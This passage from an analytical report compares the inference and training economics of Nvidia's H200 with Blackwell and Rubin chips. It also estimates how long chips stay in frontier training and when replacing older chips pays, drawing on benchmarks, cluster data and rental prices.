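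30 ÷ (2 for number format × 3.5 for networking × 2.5 for price) ≈ 1.7

The factor of 2 is there because Nvidia ran the H200 at 8 bits but the GB200 at 4, which doubles the GB200's speed. An H200 can store weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 for the arithmetic, which halves the weight data it must read from memory, the usual bottleneck. The adjustment is reasonable but perhaps a little generous to the H200. In later tests by SemiAnalysis, Blackwell's largest advantage over Hopper was 100-fold with Blackwell at 4 bits and 65-fold with both at 8 bits, which suggests a factor nearer 1.5.

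The networking factor comes from Nvidia's chart of H200 performance. Output per chip falls sharply at three points as the model spreads across more chips: from 24 tokens a second to 17 beyond eight chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 beyond 16, and from 5.5 to 3 beyond 32. Together, these drops cut speed to 29%, a 3.5-fold loss. Dividing by 3.5 is right only if the buyer can avoid the loss by joining H200s in much larger domains.

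Khan and colleagues suggest that Chinese engineers could link more than eight Hopper chips in one domain. In 2023 Nvidia advertised a switch that could link up to 256 of the chips and a system, the DGX GH200, that used it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia no longer appears to sell that system and now markets the switch for eight-chip domains, perhaps after disabling larger ones in the chip's built-in software. They think Chinese engineers could restore the capability, and as a precedent they cite Google, which joined 16 A100s in one domain in 2020.

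This is the weakest step in the argument. The DGX GH200 used modules that combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia central processor, a different product from the eight-chip H200 server. A 16-chip domain like Google's would remove only the first of the three drops, a factor of 1.4. Khan and colleagues give no example of anyone building a large domain from ordinary H200 servers, in China or elsewhere.

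The price factor of 2.5 also looks too high. In the same report, renting a B200 server costs 1.6 times as much as renting an H200 server, and a B300 server costs 1.8 times as much. The report also finds that Blackwell and the H200 offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which implies a price ratio of about 1.7, since a Blackwell chip has 1.7 times the bandwidth. Rack systems cost more per chip than servers, but SemiAnalysis' 2026 cost figures still imply that each chip in a GB300 rack costs only about 1.8 times as much per hour as an H200.

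With a price factor of 1.8, Blackwell's remaining advantage is 2.4 instead of 1.7. If H200 buyers cannot build larger domains, the networking factor also has to go:

30 ÷ (2 × 1.8) ≈ 8

Khan and colleagues' estimate for inference did not depend only on the larger domains. It ranged from near parity to a fivefold Blackwell advantage per dollar. The top of the range came from industry experts, who put the H200's penalty at 2.5 to 5 times for a typical large mixture-of-experts model at normal commercial speeds, without larger domains. The bottom came from Nvidia's finding that the GB200's lead shrank from 30 times to 5 when each user received only 4 tokens a second. Dividing that 5 by 2 for format and by 2.5 for price gives 1, which is parity.

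Four tokens are about three words, so at that speed text appears more slowly than most people read. Near parity is therefore realistic for work that nobody is waiting for, such as labelling documents overnight. The same experts said that 70 to more than 200 tokens a second is standard for a frontier model.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that measures how many tokens each type of chip produces at a given speed per user. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) reports results from nearly 1,000 chips and concentrates on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights.

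Each expert layer of R1 routes every token to eight of 256 experts. On an eight-chip server, each chip has to hold 32 experts per layer. If the operator spreads the model over 64 chips, each holds four. That frees memory for more users' requests, and each expert's weights serve more tokens every time a chip reads them. The drawback is traffic between chips, which have to send tokens to the right experts at each of these layers and then collect the results. A chip in a Blackwell rack can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack, compared with at most 100 GB/s between ordinary servers.

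The rack's advantage was larger than the 30-fold gain Nvidia had claimed. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 116 tokens a second. Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens a second per user and 65 times as many at 116. SemiAnalysis had criticised Nvidia's claim in 2024 for comparing a bad case for the H200 with a reasonable case for the GB200, but now concluded that the claim was too low.

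These H100 figures do not apply to the H200, which has much more memory. At 8 bits, R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes. Eight H100s have only 640, so the model has to spread across at least two servers and use the slow network between them. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes and can hold the whole model. The lower figure, 9.7, is also more typical, since a mid-range provider of R1 gave each user about 35 tokens a second.

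SemiAnalysis also compared the H200 with the B300 on R1, using July 2026 prices and 8-bit numbers for both chips. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and about 1,000 output tokens.

| Tokens a second per user | B300 tokens a second per chip | H200 tokens a second per chip | B300 cost per million tokens | H200 cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,852 | 1,591 | $0.11 | $0.21 |
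| 89 | 2,298 | 819 | $0.27 | $0.41 |
| 128 | 992 | 625 | $0.63 | $0.54 |

At 50 tokens a second per user, the B300 produced 3.7 times as many tokens as the H200, although it has only 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed. The time left after reading the model's weights may help explain this. At that speed, each user needs a new token every 20 milliseconds. If an eight-chip server has to read all 671 gigabytes of weights for each round of tokens, the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H200s and 10.5 on the B300s. That leaves 2.5 milliseconds for everything else on the H200s and 9.5 on the B300s, nearly four times as much. Real systems overlap these steps and often produce several tokens per round, so this calculation is only an illustration.

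At 128 tokens a second, the H200 was the cheaper chip. Only a few requests can run together at such speeds, so each round needs only some of the experts and the chips read less data. Fixed delays then take up a larger share of the time, and newer chips have not reduced them much. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth has grown two to three times per generation, but finds no improvement in the delay before data starts to arrive.

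The gap was smaller for a different model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs H200* (2026) tested a Chinese model family with a trillion weights. At 40 tokens a second per user, the B300 produced 2.5 times as many tokens per chip as the H200, and the H200 cost 36% more per token.

These results fit the estimate by Khan and colleagues fairly well when both chips are in eight-chip servers. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports a larger advantage for the rack, at 12 to 19 times per chip and 6 to 10 times per dollar, depending on the speed per user. That is well above the fivefold maximum in the Institute for Progress report, but about what Nvidia's 30-fold claim implies if buyers cannot join H200s in larger domains.

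### Where racks and newer chips help less

In the InferenceX results for R1 at 60 tokens a second per user, a GB200 in a rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200, which has the same type of processor but sits in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token, because the small batches of work fitted within one server. This is almost the opposite of the pattern described by Khan and colleagues' experts, who had said that slow networking becomes a major problem for many mixture-of-experts models only above 300 tokens a second per user.

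The same happened with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 200 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost at $1.41 per million tokens on a B300 server and $2.10 on a GB300 rack. A company that sells very fast responses at a premium may therefore lose little by not having racks.

Software can also change the ranking. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that removes many of the pauses between steps of the calculation. With it, an eight-chip B200 server produced 340 tokens a second for a single user of the Chinese model GLM-5, almost twice the previous best, set by a GB300 rack. TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each server, so it suits few services. But the result shows that even recent chips had been running far below their potential at high per-user speeds. Based on bandwidth alone, eight H200s could reach about 900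 tokens a second on the same model.

For ordinary serving, better software has mostly widened the gap between the H200 and the B200. Patel and colleagues found that the H200's results on R1 in an eight-chip server did not change between October 2025 and February 2026, because its software was already close to the chip's limits. Over about the same period, the B200's throughput doubled at some speeds.

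Software also explains the poor performance of AMD's MI325X. Although it is faster than the H200 on paper, in InferenceX it could serve R1 at only 13 to 35 tokens a second per user, against 30 to 90 for the H200. AMD had not submitted MI325X results that used separate groups of chips for prompts and answers, possibly because of software problems on its older products. The legal limits on processing speed and bandwidth do not account for these software differences.

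### Agents and the spread of rack systems

During 2026, demand shifted towards work that suits racks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming in many steps, now account for most inference traffic. SemiAnalysis built a new benchmark from recorded coding sessions because its older tests, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, no longer resembled typical use. The new benchmark's median input is 140,000 tokens. Most of that text is left over from earlier steps, and a chip that can keep the results of processing it in memory does not have to process it again. Memory capacity therefore matters more than before, and a GB300 has 278 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200 and 80 for the H100.

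Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, responded in November with the Inference Performance Index, which models how much agent work a chip can do (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, Nexithon Technologies reports, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of an H100. A separate benchmark of agent work had produced a similar result in June, showing a 20-fold lead over Hopper (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*).

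The index also gives a B300 in an eight-chip server about half the capacity of a GB300 in a rack. The rack's larger domain thus accounts for a factor of 1.9, and the chip and its memory account for the remaining factor of about 13. The H200's memory is faster than the H100's and 76% larger, so its gap to the GB300 is smaller than 25-fold, though probably still much larger than 2.5-fold.

Rack systems were already common when agents became the main workload. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, together about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Most of these chips go into 72-chip racks. Patel and colleagues write that all the top AI companies spread large mixture-of-experts models over many chips and serve them in 4 bits. They give no figures, and "all" may be an overstatement, but the benchmarks show that these methods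 save a lot of money. Unlike 4-bit training, 4-bit serving seems to have become normal practice at the frontier.

As a result, arithmetic speed has become a worse guide to what a fleet of chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Koparkar (2026) claims in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that a Rubin rack running coding agents produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack. Nvidia took the measurements itself, and "up to" again refers to the most favourable point on a curve. But independent tests confirmed Nvidia's earlier 30-fold claim, from 2024, for the kind of work it described, so a large improvement is likely. It would come on top of the existing gap between the H200 and the GB300.

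The table below shows the gap by workload. The cost column is the cost of doing the work on the older chip divided by the cost of doing the same work on the newer one. The best-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, are large mixture-of-experts models, so for Chinese companies the serving rows matter at least as much as the training rows.

| Workload | Newer chip | Older chip | Newer chip's advantage per chip | Relative cost on older chip | Basis |
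|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 8-bit | B300 server | H200 server | 2.25 | about 1.5 | Khan and colleagues' estimate |
| Training, half in 4 bits | B300 server | H200 server | 3.4 | about 2.2 | calculated from their inputs |
| Training, all in 4 bits | B300 server | H200 server | 6.75 | 4.4 to 5 | Khan and colleagues' estimate |
| Serving a large model at 4 tokens a second per user | GB200 rack | H200 server | 5 | 1.0 to 1.4 | Nvidia's test, adjusted for format and price |
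| Serving Kimi K2 models at 40 tokens a second | B300 server | H200 server | 2.5 | about 1.4 | SemiAnalysis test |
| Serving DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second | B300 server | H200 server | 3.7 | 2.0 | SemiAnalysis test |
| Serving DeepSeek R1 at 128 tokens a second | B300 server | H200 server | 1.6 | 0.9 | SemiAnalysis test |
| Serving from a 72-chip rack | GB300 rack | H200 server | 12 to 19 | 6 to 10 | SemiAnalysis test |
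| Agents with long inputs | GB300 rack | H100 server | about 25 | not estimated | Epoch AI model |

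## How quickly do new generations push a chip out of frontier training?

An export-eligible chip falls further behind as the best American chip improves, even if the rules don't change. The H200 had 26% of the leading chip's total processing performance (TPP) in December 2025 and 11% a year later. But relative speed is a poor guide to when a chip becomes obsolete for frontier training, meaning when developers stop using it to train the largest models of the day. The typical leading chip since 2017 has stayed in frontier training for about four years after its release.

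### Nvidia's releases from the A100 to Feynman

A chip's release date can mean the announcement, the first shipment or the start of volume supply, and these can be a year apart. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and began shipping it that October. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $1.8 billion on it in the first quarter of 2023 and $13.4 billion in the fourth, in 2025 dollars.

| Chip | Announced | First shipments | Volume supply | TPP |
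|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | May 2020 | 2020 | 4,992 |
| H100 | March 2022 | October 2022 | during 2023 | 15,832 |
| H200 | November 2023 | 2024 | second half of 2024 | 15,832 |
| B200 | March 2024 | late 2024 | early 2025 | 40,000 |
| B300 | March 2025 | mid-2025 | second half of 2025 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | named June 2024, launched January 2026 | August 2026 | autumn 2026 | 140,000 |
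| Rubin Ultra | on the roadmap by March 2025 | planned for 2027 | – | about 280,000 |
| Feynman | March 2025 | planned for 2028 | – | not published |

Rubin Ultra's TPP is an estimate. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* reports that the chip will be twice as fast as Rubin and have four compute dies instead of two.

Nvidia first indicated a yearly release schedule in a financial presentation in October 2023. Khan and colleagues describe the change as a move from a new generation every two to three years to roughly one a year. Products now come out at about that pace, but new architectures still take about two years. The A100 came three years after the V100, and the H100 about two and a half years after the A100. Blackwell followed Hopper after about two years, and Rubin followed Blackwell after a little less. Products come out roughly every year because Nvidia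 now sells an upgraded chip between architectures, such as the H200, the B300 or Rubin Ultra.

So far these upgrades have done little for 8-bit training, since neither the H200 nor the B300 was faster at 8 bits than the chip before it. Nvidia's best chip has therefore become faster at 8 bits only twice since October 2022, by a factor of 2.5 with Blackwell and 3.5 with Rubin. Rubin Ultra would be the first of the upgrades to bring a large gain, because it doubles the number of dies.

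Nvidia has mostly kept to its recent roadmap. In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported that the B300 would arrive in the second half of that year and Rubin in 2026. Both came on time. GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* gave a planned 8-bit speed for the Rubin rack that works out at about 16,700 trillion operations a second per chip, slightly below the final specification of 17,500 trillion. In November 2026, Nvidia said its roadmap was on track. Feynman may be harder to deliver on time, since Jon Peddie Research reports that it will stack compute dies, a first for Nvidia, and use a new 1.6-nanometre manufacturing process.

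### How fast a fixed chip falls behind

Suppose the best chip improves by a factor *g* each year. If an unchanging chip starts with a share *s* of the leader's performance, then after *t* years

relative performance = s ÷ g^t.

Rubin's TPP is 28 times the A100's, and their first shipments were six and a quarter years apart, so

g = 28^(1/6.25) ≈ 1.7.

At that rate, a fixed chip's share halves about every 16 months. Part of the growth comes from shorter number formats, and at 16 bits *g* is only about 1.5.

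Performance per dollar grows more slowly, because newer chips also cost more. Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading chips is about 37% a year, or *g* = 1.37. For each chip's price, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server at the chip's release by eight and adjusted for inflation.

The H200 also starts from a higher share on this measure. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB300s at the end of 2025 bought 2.33 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s, so the H200's share was 43%. Without the GB300's extra 4-bit speed, which accounts for a factor of 1.5, the share would be 64%, close to the 70% that Khan and colleagues calculated for 8-bit training.

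| Years after December 2025 | H200's share of the best chip's TPP (g = 1.7) | H200's share of the best chip's TPP per dollar (g = 1.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 9% | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |

The formula assumes smooth progress, but new chips raise TPP in steps. It predicts that the H200 would have had 16% of the best chip's TPP in December 2026, while the real figure was 11%. The prediction was too high because it started from December 2025, when the leading chip would soon be overtaken. Rubin arrived eight months later with more than twice that chip's TPP. If Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 as planned, the H200's share will drop to about 6%.

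Performance per dollar has also risen in steps. Epoch AI found that, across the chips customers bought and weighted by spending, it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Growth averaged 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 30%. If growth continued at 49%, the H200's share would be 9% after four years instead of 12%.

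The per-dollar column also assumes that the H200's price stays the same. Prices of older chips usually fall, which slows the decline.

### How long earlier chips stayed at the frontier

Developers may keep using a chip after a better one appears. Epoch AI measured how long they used each design to train frontier models, which it defined as the ten largest by training compute at the time of publication. A chip's frontier lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have used it. The study covered data-centre chips, including Google's TPUs, but not consumer graphics cards.

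Some chips might still have been used to train more frontier models, so Epoch AI excluded any design used to train one published in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because, for chips from the V100 onwards, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were no longer than that. This rule removed two of the 14 designs.

| Models counted | Chips | Designs | Median lifespan (years) | Range (years) |
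|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Frontier | older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| All notable models | V100 and newer | 9 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 6.5 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's broader list of notable models, which includes smaller models. The median is lower because this list adds less popular chips that developers soon dropped. But the longest lifespan is 6.5 years, so developers can keep training smaller models on a chip well after it has left the frontier.

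Five designs are a very small sample. If they were independent draws from the same distribution, the true median would fall outside their range with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. The data therefore support a typical lifespan between 2.3 and 4.5 years, but not an estimate as precise as "about four years".

It's also unclear how much lifespans really grew after the V100. Earlier designs each trained an average of 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for the V100 and later designs. A chip that trains more models is more likely to have trained one late, which lengthens its measured lifespan.

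Missing data add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI could identify the training chips for only 64 of 88 frontier models. It determined that 15 of the other 24 could not affect the results, and it expects any effect from the remaining nine to be small because they are only about 10% of the total. That may be too optimistic, since a chip's lifespan depends only on the last frontier model trained on it. If one of the nine used an old chip, it could add months to that chip's lifespan. None of the nine could shorten a lifespan, so the missing data can only make the estimates too low.

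The seven-month rule probably also makes the estimated lifespans too short, because a chip that seemed finished may be used for frontier training again and the excluded chips may turn out to last the longest. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the estimates too long. These errors partly cancel out, and the small sample is probably the bigger problem.

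### When Hopper's time runs out

Applying these lifespans to Hopper requires choosing a release date, and the choice makes a difference of at least a year and a half. Khan and colleagues date the H200's release to March 2024 in one place and late 2024 in another.

| Counting from | Shortest lifespan (2.3 years) | Median (3.9 years) | Longest (4.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2022 | early 2025 | September 2026 | spring 2027 |
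| H200, March 2024 | mid-2026 | early 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| H200, late 2024 | early 2027 | autumn 2028 | spring 2029 |

Khan and colleagues suggest that the H200's later release could keep it in frontier use well beyond 2026. The H100's release date is a better starting point for estimating how long the H200 will be used in frontier training, because both chips contain the same processor die, the GH100. The H200's larger memory makes big models easier to train, so developers might keep H200s a little longer than H100s, but probably not two years longer.

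Hopper has lasted longer than the shortest lifespan in the sample. In December 2025, more than three years after the H100 first shipped, Khan and colleagues found that most recently published frontier models had used Hopper chips, and they knew of no published model trained on Blackwell. Counting from the H100's date, Hopper passed the median lifespan in September 2026 and would reach the longest in spring 2027. The last frontier model trained on Hopper will therefore probably appear by about then, if it hasn't already.

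### Hopper's share of the largest clusters

Khan and colleagues also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper in December 2025, including the top seven. A year later, Hopper had almost certainly disappeared from the top five. Epoch AI lists the largest AI data centres in late November 2026 by computing power, in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
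|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B200 and B300 as the chips at Colossus 2, and Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium chips. Sales figures make it very unlikely that the other three sites depend on Hopper chips. All five sites began operating between June and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the second half of that year, buyers worldwide spent about $3.9 billion on H100s and H200s, enough for about 150,000 chips. The five sites together have the computing power of 4.85 million such chips. Their owners could have moved in older Hoppers from elsewhere, but would have needed millions.

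Still, the drop from 18 of 20 to none of five exaggerates how much changed in a year, because the two lists come from different databases. The older one, which Epoch AI has since retired, relied on public announcements and covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. The newer one also uses satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage at 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026. In the newer database, Amazon's New Carlisle site had become the world's largest by June 2025, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta overtook it in October. Hopper had therefore lost the top places before Khan and colleagues published their finding.

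Public announcements can lag far behind deployment. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks publicly documented clusters, counted about 100,000 GB200s and GB300s in operation in mid-2026. By then, SpaceXAI had disclosed about 110,000 GB200s and at least 220,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 alone, according to Epoch AI. Hopper clusters are older and better documented, so a list based on announcements will overstate their share.

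Hopper's share of all computing power is a steadier measure. Khan and colleagues estimated that Hopper would make up 35% of the combined 8-bit capacity of Hopper and Blackwell at the end of 2025. Their figures imply about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of Hopper, or about a quarter of the world total, which was more than 15 million according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and buyers had largely stopped ordering Hopper by the end of 2025, so its share had probably fallen to around a tenth by late 2026.

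This evidence doesn't prove that developers have stopped using Hopper for frontier training. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can divide a site among many users and jobs. Training a frontier model may therefore require only part of a large Blackwell site, or all of an older Hopper one.

### Has the annual cycle shortened lifespans yet?

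Buyers now move on from individual chips faster, but they have stayed with the Blackwell generation almost as long as they did with Hopper. Hopper's H100 and H200 were together the best-selling AI chips for eight quarters, from early 2023 to the end of 2024. Blackwell's GB200 then led for only two quarters before the GB300, also a Blackwell chip, overtook it. By the quarter to October 2026, Blackwell had led for about seven quarters, and Rubin was still a small part of Nvidia's sales.

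The largest Hopper cluster lost its position mainly because rival clusters were bigger. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data centre for most of the period from September 2024 to June 2025, when it held 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s. In February 2025 it had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has 7.4 times as much. Faster chips account for a factor of about 2.5, and having more chips accounts for the remaining factor of 3.

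Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a *g* of about 3.3. A cluster of fixed size therefore falls behind much faster than the chips inside it. The next increase may come from Rubin chips. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a Meta site in Louisiana that could hold about 480,000 of them by 2028, equal to 4.3 million H100s.

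The time it takes to put a new chip to work limits how far lifespans can shrink. Blackwell began shipping in late 2024, but a year later Khan and colleagues still knew of no published model trained on it. Customers first had to install the chips and get them working together, then train and release a model. A yearly product cycle does little to shorten those steps, and until they are complete, frontier models continue to come from the previous generation.

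The lifespan data can't yet show whether the annual cycle has affected frontier lifespans. The five designs behind the 3.9-year median include the V100 and the A100, which Nvidia released long before its roadmap changed. The first test is the H100, whose lifespan will be at or below that median if no frontier model trained on Hopper appears after September 2026. Under the seven-month rule, Epoch AI could not confirm this before spring 2027. The B200 would have to train its last frontier model by early 2027 to have a shorter frontier lifespan than any design since the V100, and Epoch AI could not confirm that before autumn 2027.

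## When does it stop paying to run an older chip?

A chip that has left frontier training can still serve models to users, train smaller ones or label data. Its working life then ends in one of four ways:

- It breaks.
- It can no longer run current models well, because it has too little memory or its maker has stopped updating its software.
- It still works, but running it costs more per unit of work than buying and running a new chip.
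- Its electricity supply would earn more if a newer chip used it.

### Failures and lost software support

Estimates of how often AI chips fail differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because people count different events. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. People often quote this as an annual failure rate of about 9%, but Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta counted interruptions, and that most memory errors need only a restart.

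Replacements are a better measure. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that the operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. Zeoli converts this to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. Because only two H100s were replaced, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips were also used lightly, with the A100s busy only about half the time and the newly installed H100s about a fifth.

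The operators of France's Jean Zay supercomputer keep its chips busy 85–94% of the time for five to six years, then move them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Sayers's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (2026) that data centres wear chips out in one to three years. Zeoli traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilisation.

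Cloud companies have usually retired chips that still worked. By Zeoli's count, they withdrew Nvidia's K80, V100 and P100 about seven, eight and nine years after launch, respectively. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, its programming software, in August 2025. A chip can be technically obsolete for one job but still useful for another. Eight H100s do not have enough memory to hold DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits, but a single H100 can run many smaller models.

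### The replacement rule

An operator that already owns a chip cannot recover the purchase price by switching it off, so only future costs matter. The operator should keep the old chip as long as

running cost of old chip ÷ its output < (purchase cost + running cost of new chip) ÷ its output,

with every cost and output measured per hour. If the old chip has a resale value, the amount it will lose by staying in service counts as part of its running cost.

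Suppose an operator is considering replacing its H200s with B300s, both in eight-chip servers. Khan and colleagues put the power draw at 10.2 kilowatts for the H200 server and 15.1 for the B300 server. Assume that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, including the power for cooling, and that the building, maintenance and staff cost another 25 cents an hour per kilowatt. Assume also that a B300, with its share of the server and network, costs $70,000, spread over five years without interest. That is about 1.8 times the $40,000 that Zeoli gives for an H100 in 2023. The throughput figures come from SemiAnalysis' test of DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second per user.

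| Per chip | H200, already owned | New B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | 1.28 kW | 1.89 kW |
| Electricity per hour | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| Building, maintenance and staff per hour | $0.32 | $0.47 |
| Purchase cost per hour | – | $1.60 |
| Total per hour | $0.45 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per hour | 5.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.078 | $0.107 |

The H200 is worth keeping because its tokens cost 27% less than the B300's. It would still be worth keeping if the price of electricity doubled, with token costs of $0.100 for the H200 and $0.116 for the B300.

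A new chip costs about five times as much per hour as the old one costs to run, so replacement pays only if the new chip does more than five times the work. The B300 does only 2.25 times as much in 8-bit training and 3.7 times as much in this test. But on large mixture-of-experts models, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack produces 12 to 19 times as many tokens as an H200. An operator who could buy these racks at normal prices should stop using H200s for that work, and would do better to move them to other jobs than to scrap them.

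### When there is no spare power

The calculation so far assumes that the operator can always get more electricity, and so can install B300s beside its H200s and earn money from both. But in much of the United States, new sites wait a long time for a power connection, and how soon power arrives matters more than what it costs (*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

Suppose the operator has one megawatt and cannot get more. That is enough for 784 H200s, which produce 4.5 billion tokens an hour, or 530 B300s, which produce 11.2 billion. In this example running costs depend only on power, so they come to $350 an hour either way. The B300s cost a further $847 an hour to buy and produce 6.67 billion more tokens:

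$847 ÷ 6,670 million tokens ≈ $0.13 per million tokens.

Replacement therefore pays if a million tokens earn more than about 13 cents. In October 2026 an H200 rented for $3.62 an hour, according to a price list in Mills (2026), *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*. At this throughput, that is 63 cents per million tokens, well above the threshold. With power scarce, the operator should replace the H200s, although they are still cheaper to run.

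Rack-scale systems strengthen the case for replacing older chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. On the models that suit them best, GB300s would produce 7 to 12 times as many tokens as H200s from the same power.

Even so, operators do not seem to be clearing out Hopper chips on a large scale. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) observes that owners rarely dismantle or move an installed rack. Converting a hall to Blackwell racks means adding liquid cooling and losing income during the work. The new chips have also been hard to get. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due online before August or September.

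### What older chips earn

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what an old chip is worth. The series below combines figures from Zeoli, SemiAnalysis, Mills, and Khan et al. with a transaction index reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Chip | Date | Rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $4.10 | Amazon's launch price |
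| A100 | October 2026 | $1.35–1.38 | marketplace list |
| H100 | summer 2023 | over $8 | market peak |
| H100 | mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| H100 | early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| H100 | October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| H100 | October 2026 | $2.74 | transaction index |
| H200 | December 2025 | $2.82 | median server rental |
| H200 | October 2026 | $3.62 | marketplace list |

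The table mixes different kinds of price, so its figures are not directly comparable. In mid-October 2026, for example, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53, almost 30% above the transaction index. The drop to $1.70 in 2025 looks steeper than it was because the table switches from spot prices to one-year contracts. But the one-year contract price rose 38% in the next five months, when the H100 was already more than three years old. H100 and H200 rents were still rising in the last week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

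Rents for the oldest chips did not recover. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups advertised rents by the chip's age. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. These medians are only a rough guide because the mix of listings changes from month to month.

An A100 rents for about a third of what it did in 2020 but still makes money. Zeoli estimates the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, less than a third of what it earns. In August 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's release.

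Resale prices are much harder to find. Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Cape Fear Advisors also found that loan agreements forbid CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, from selling the servers in the ordinary course of business.

### How a shortage supports old chips

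A customer who needs computing power will pay roughly as much for work done on an old chip as for the same work on a new one. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes, about twice the $5.16 that Khan and colleagues' median implied a year earlier. If a B300 does 3.7 times the work of an H200, the H200 is worth up to $2.95 an hour. For 8-bit training, where the ratio is 2.25, it is worth up to $4.82. The October list price of $3.62 is between these two values.

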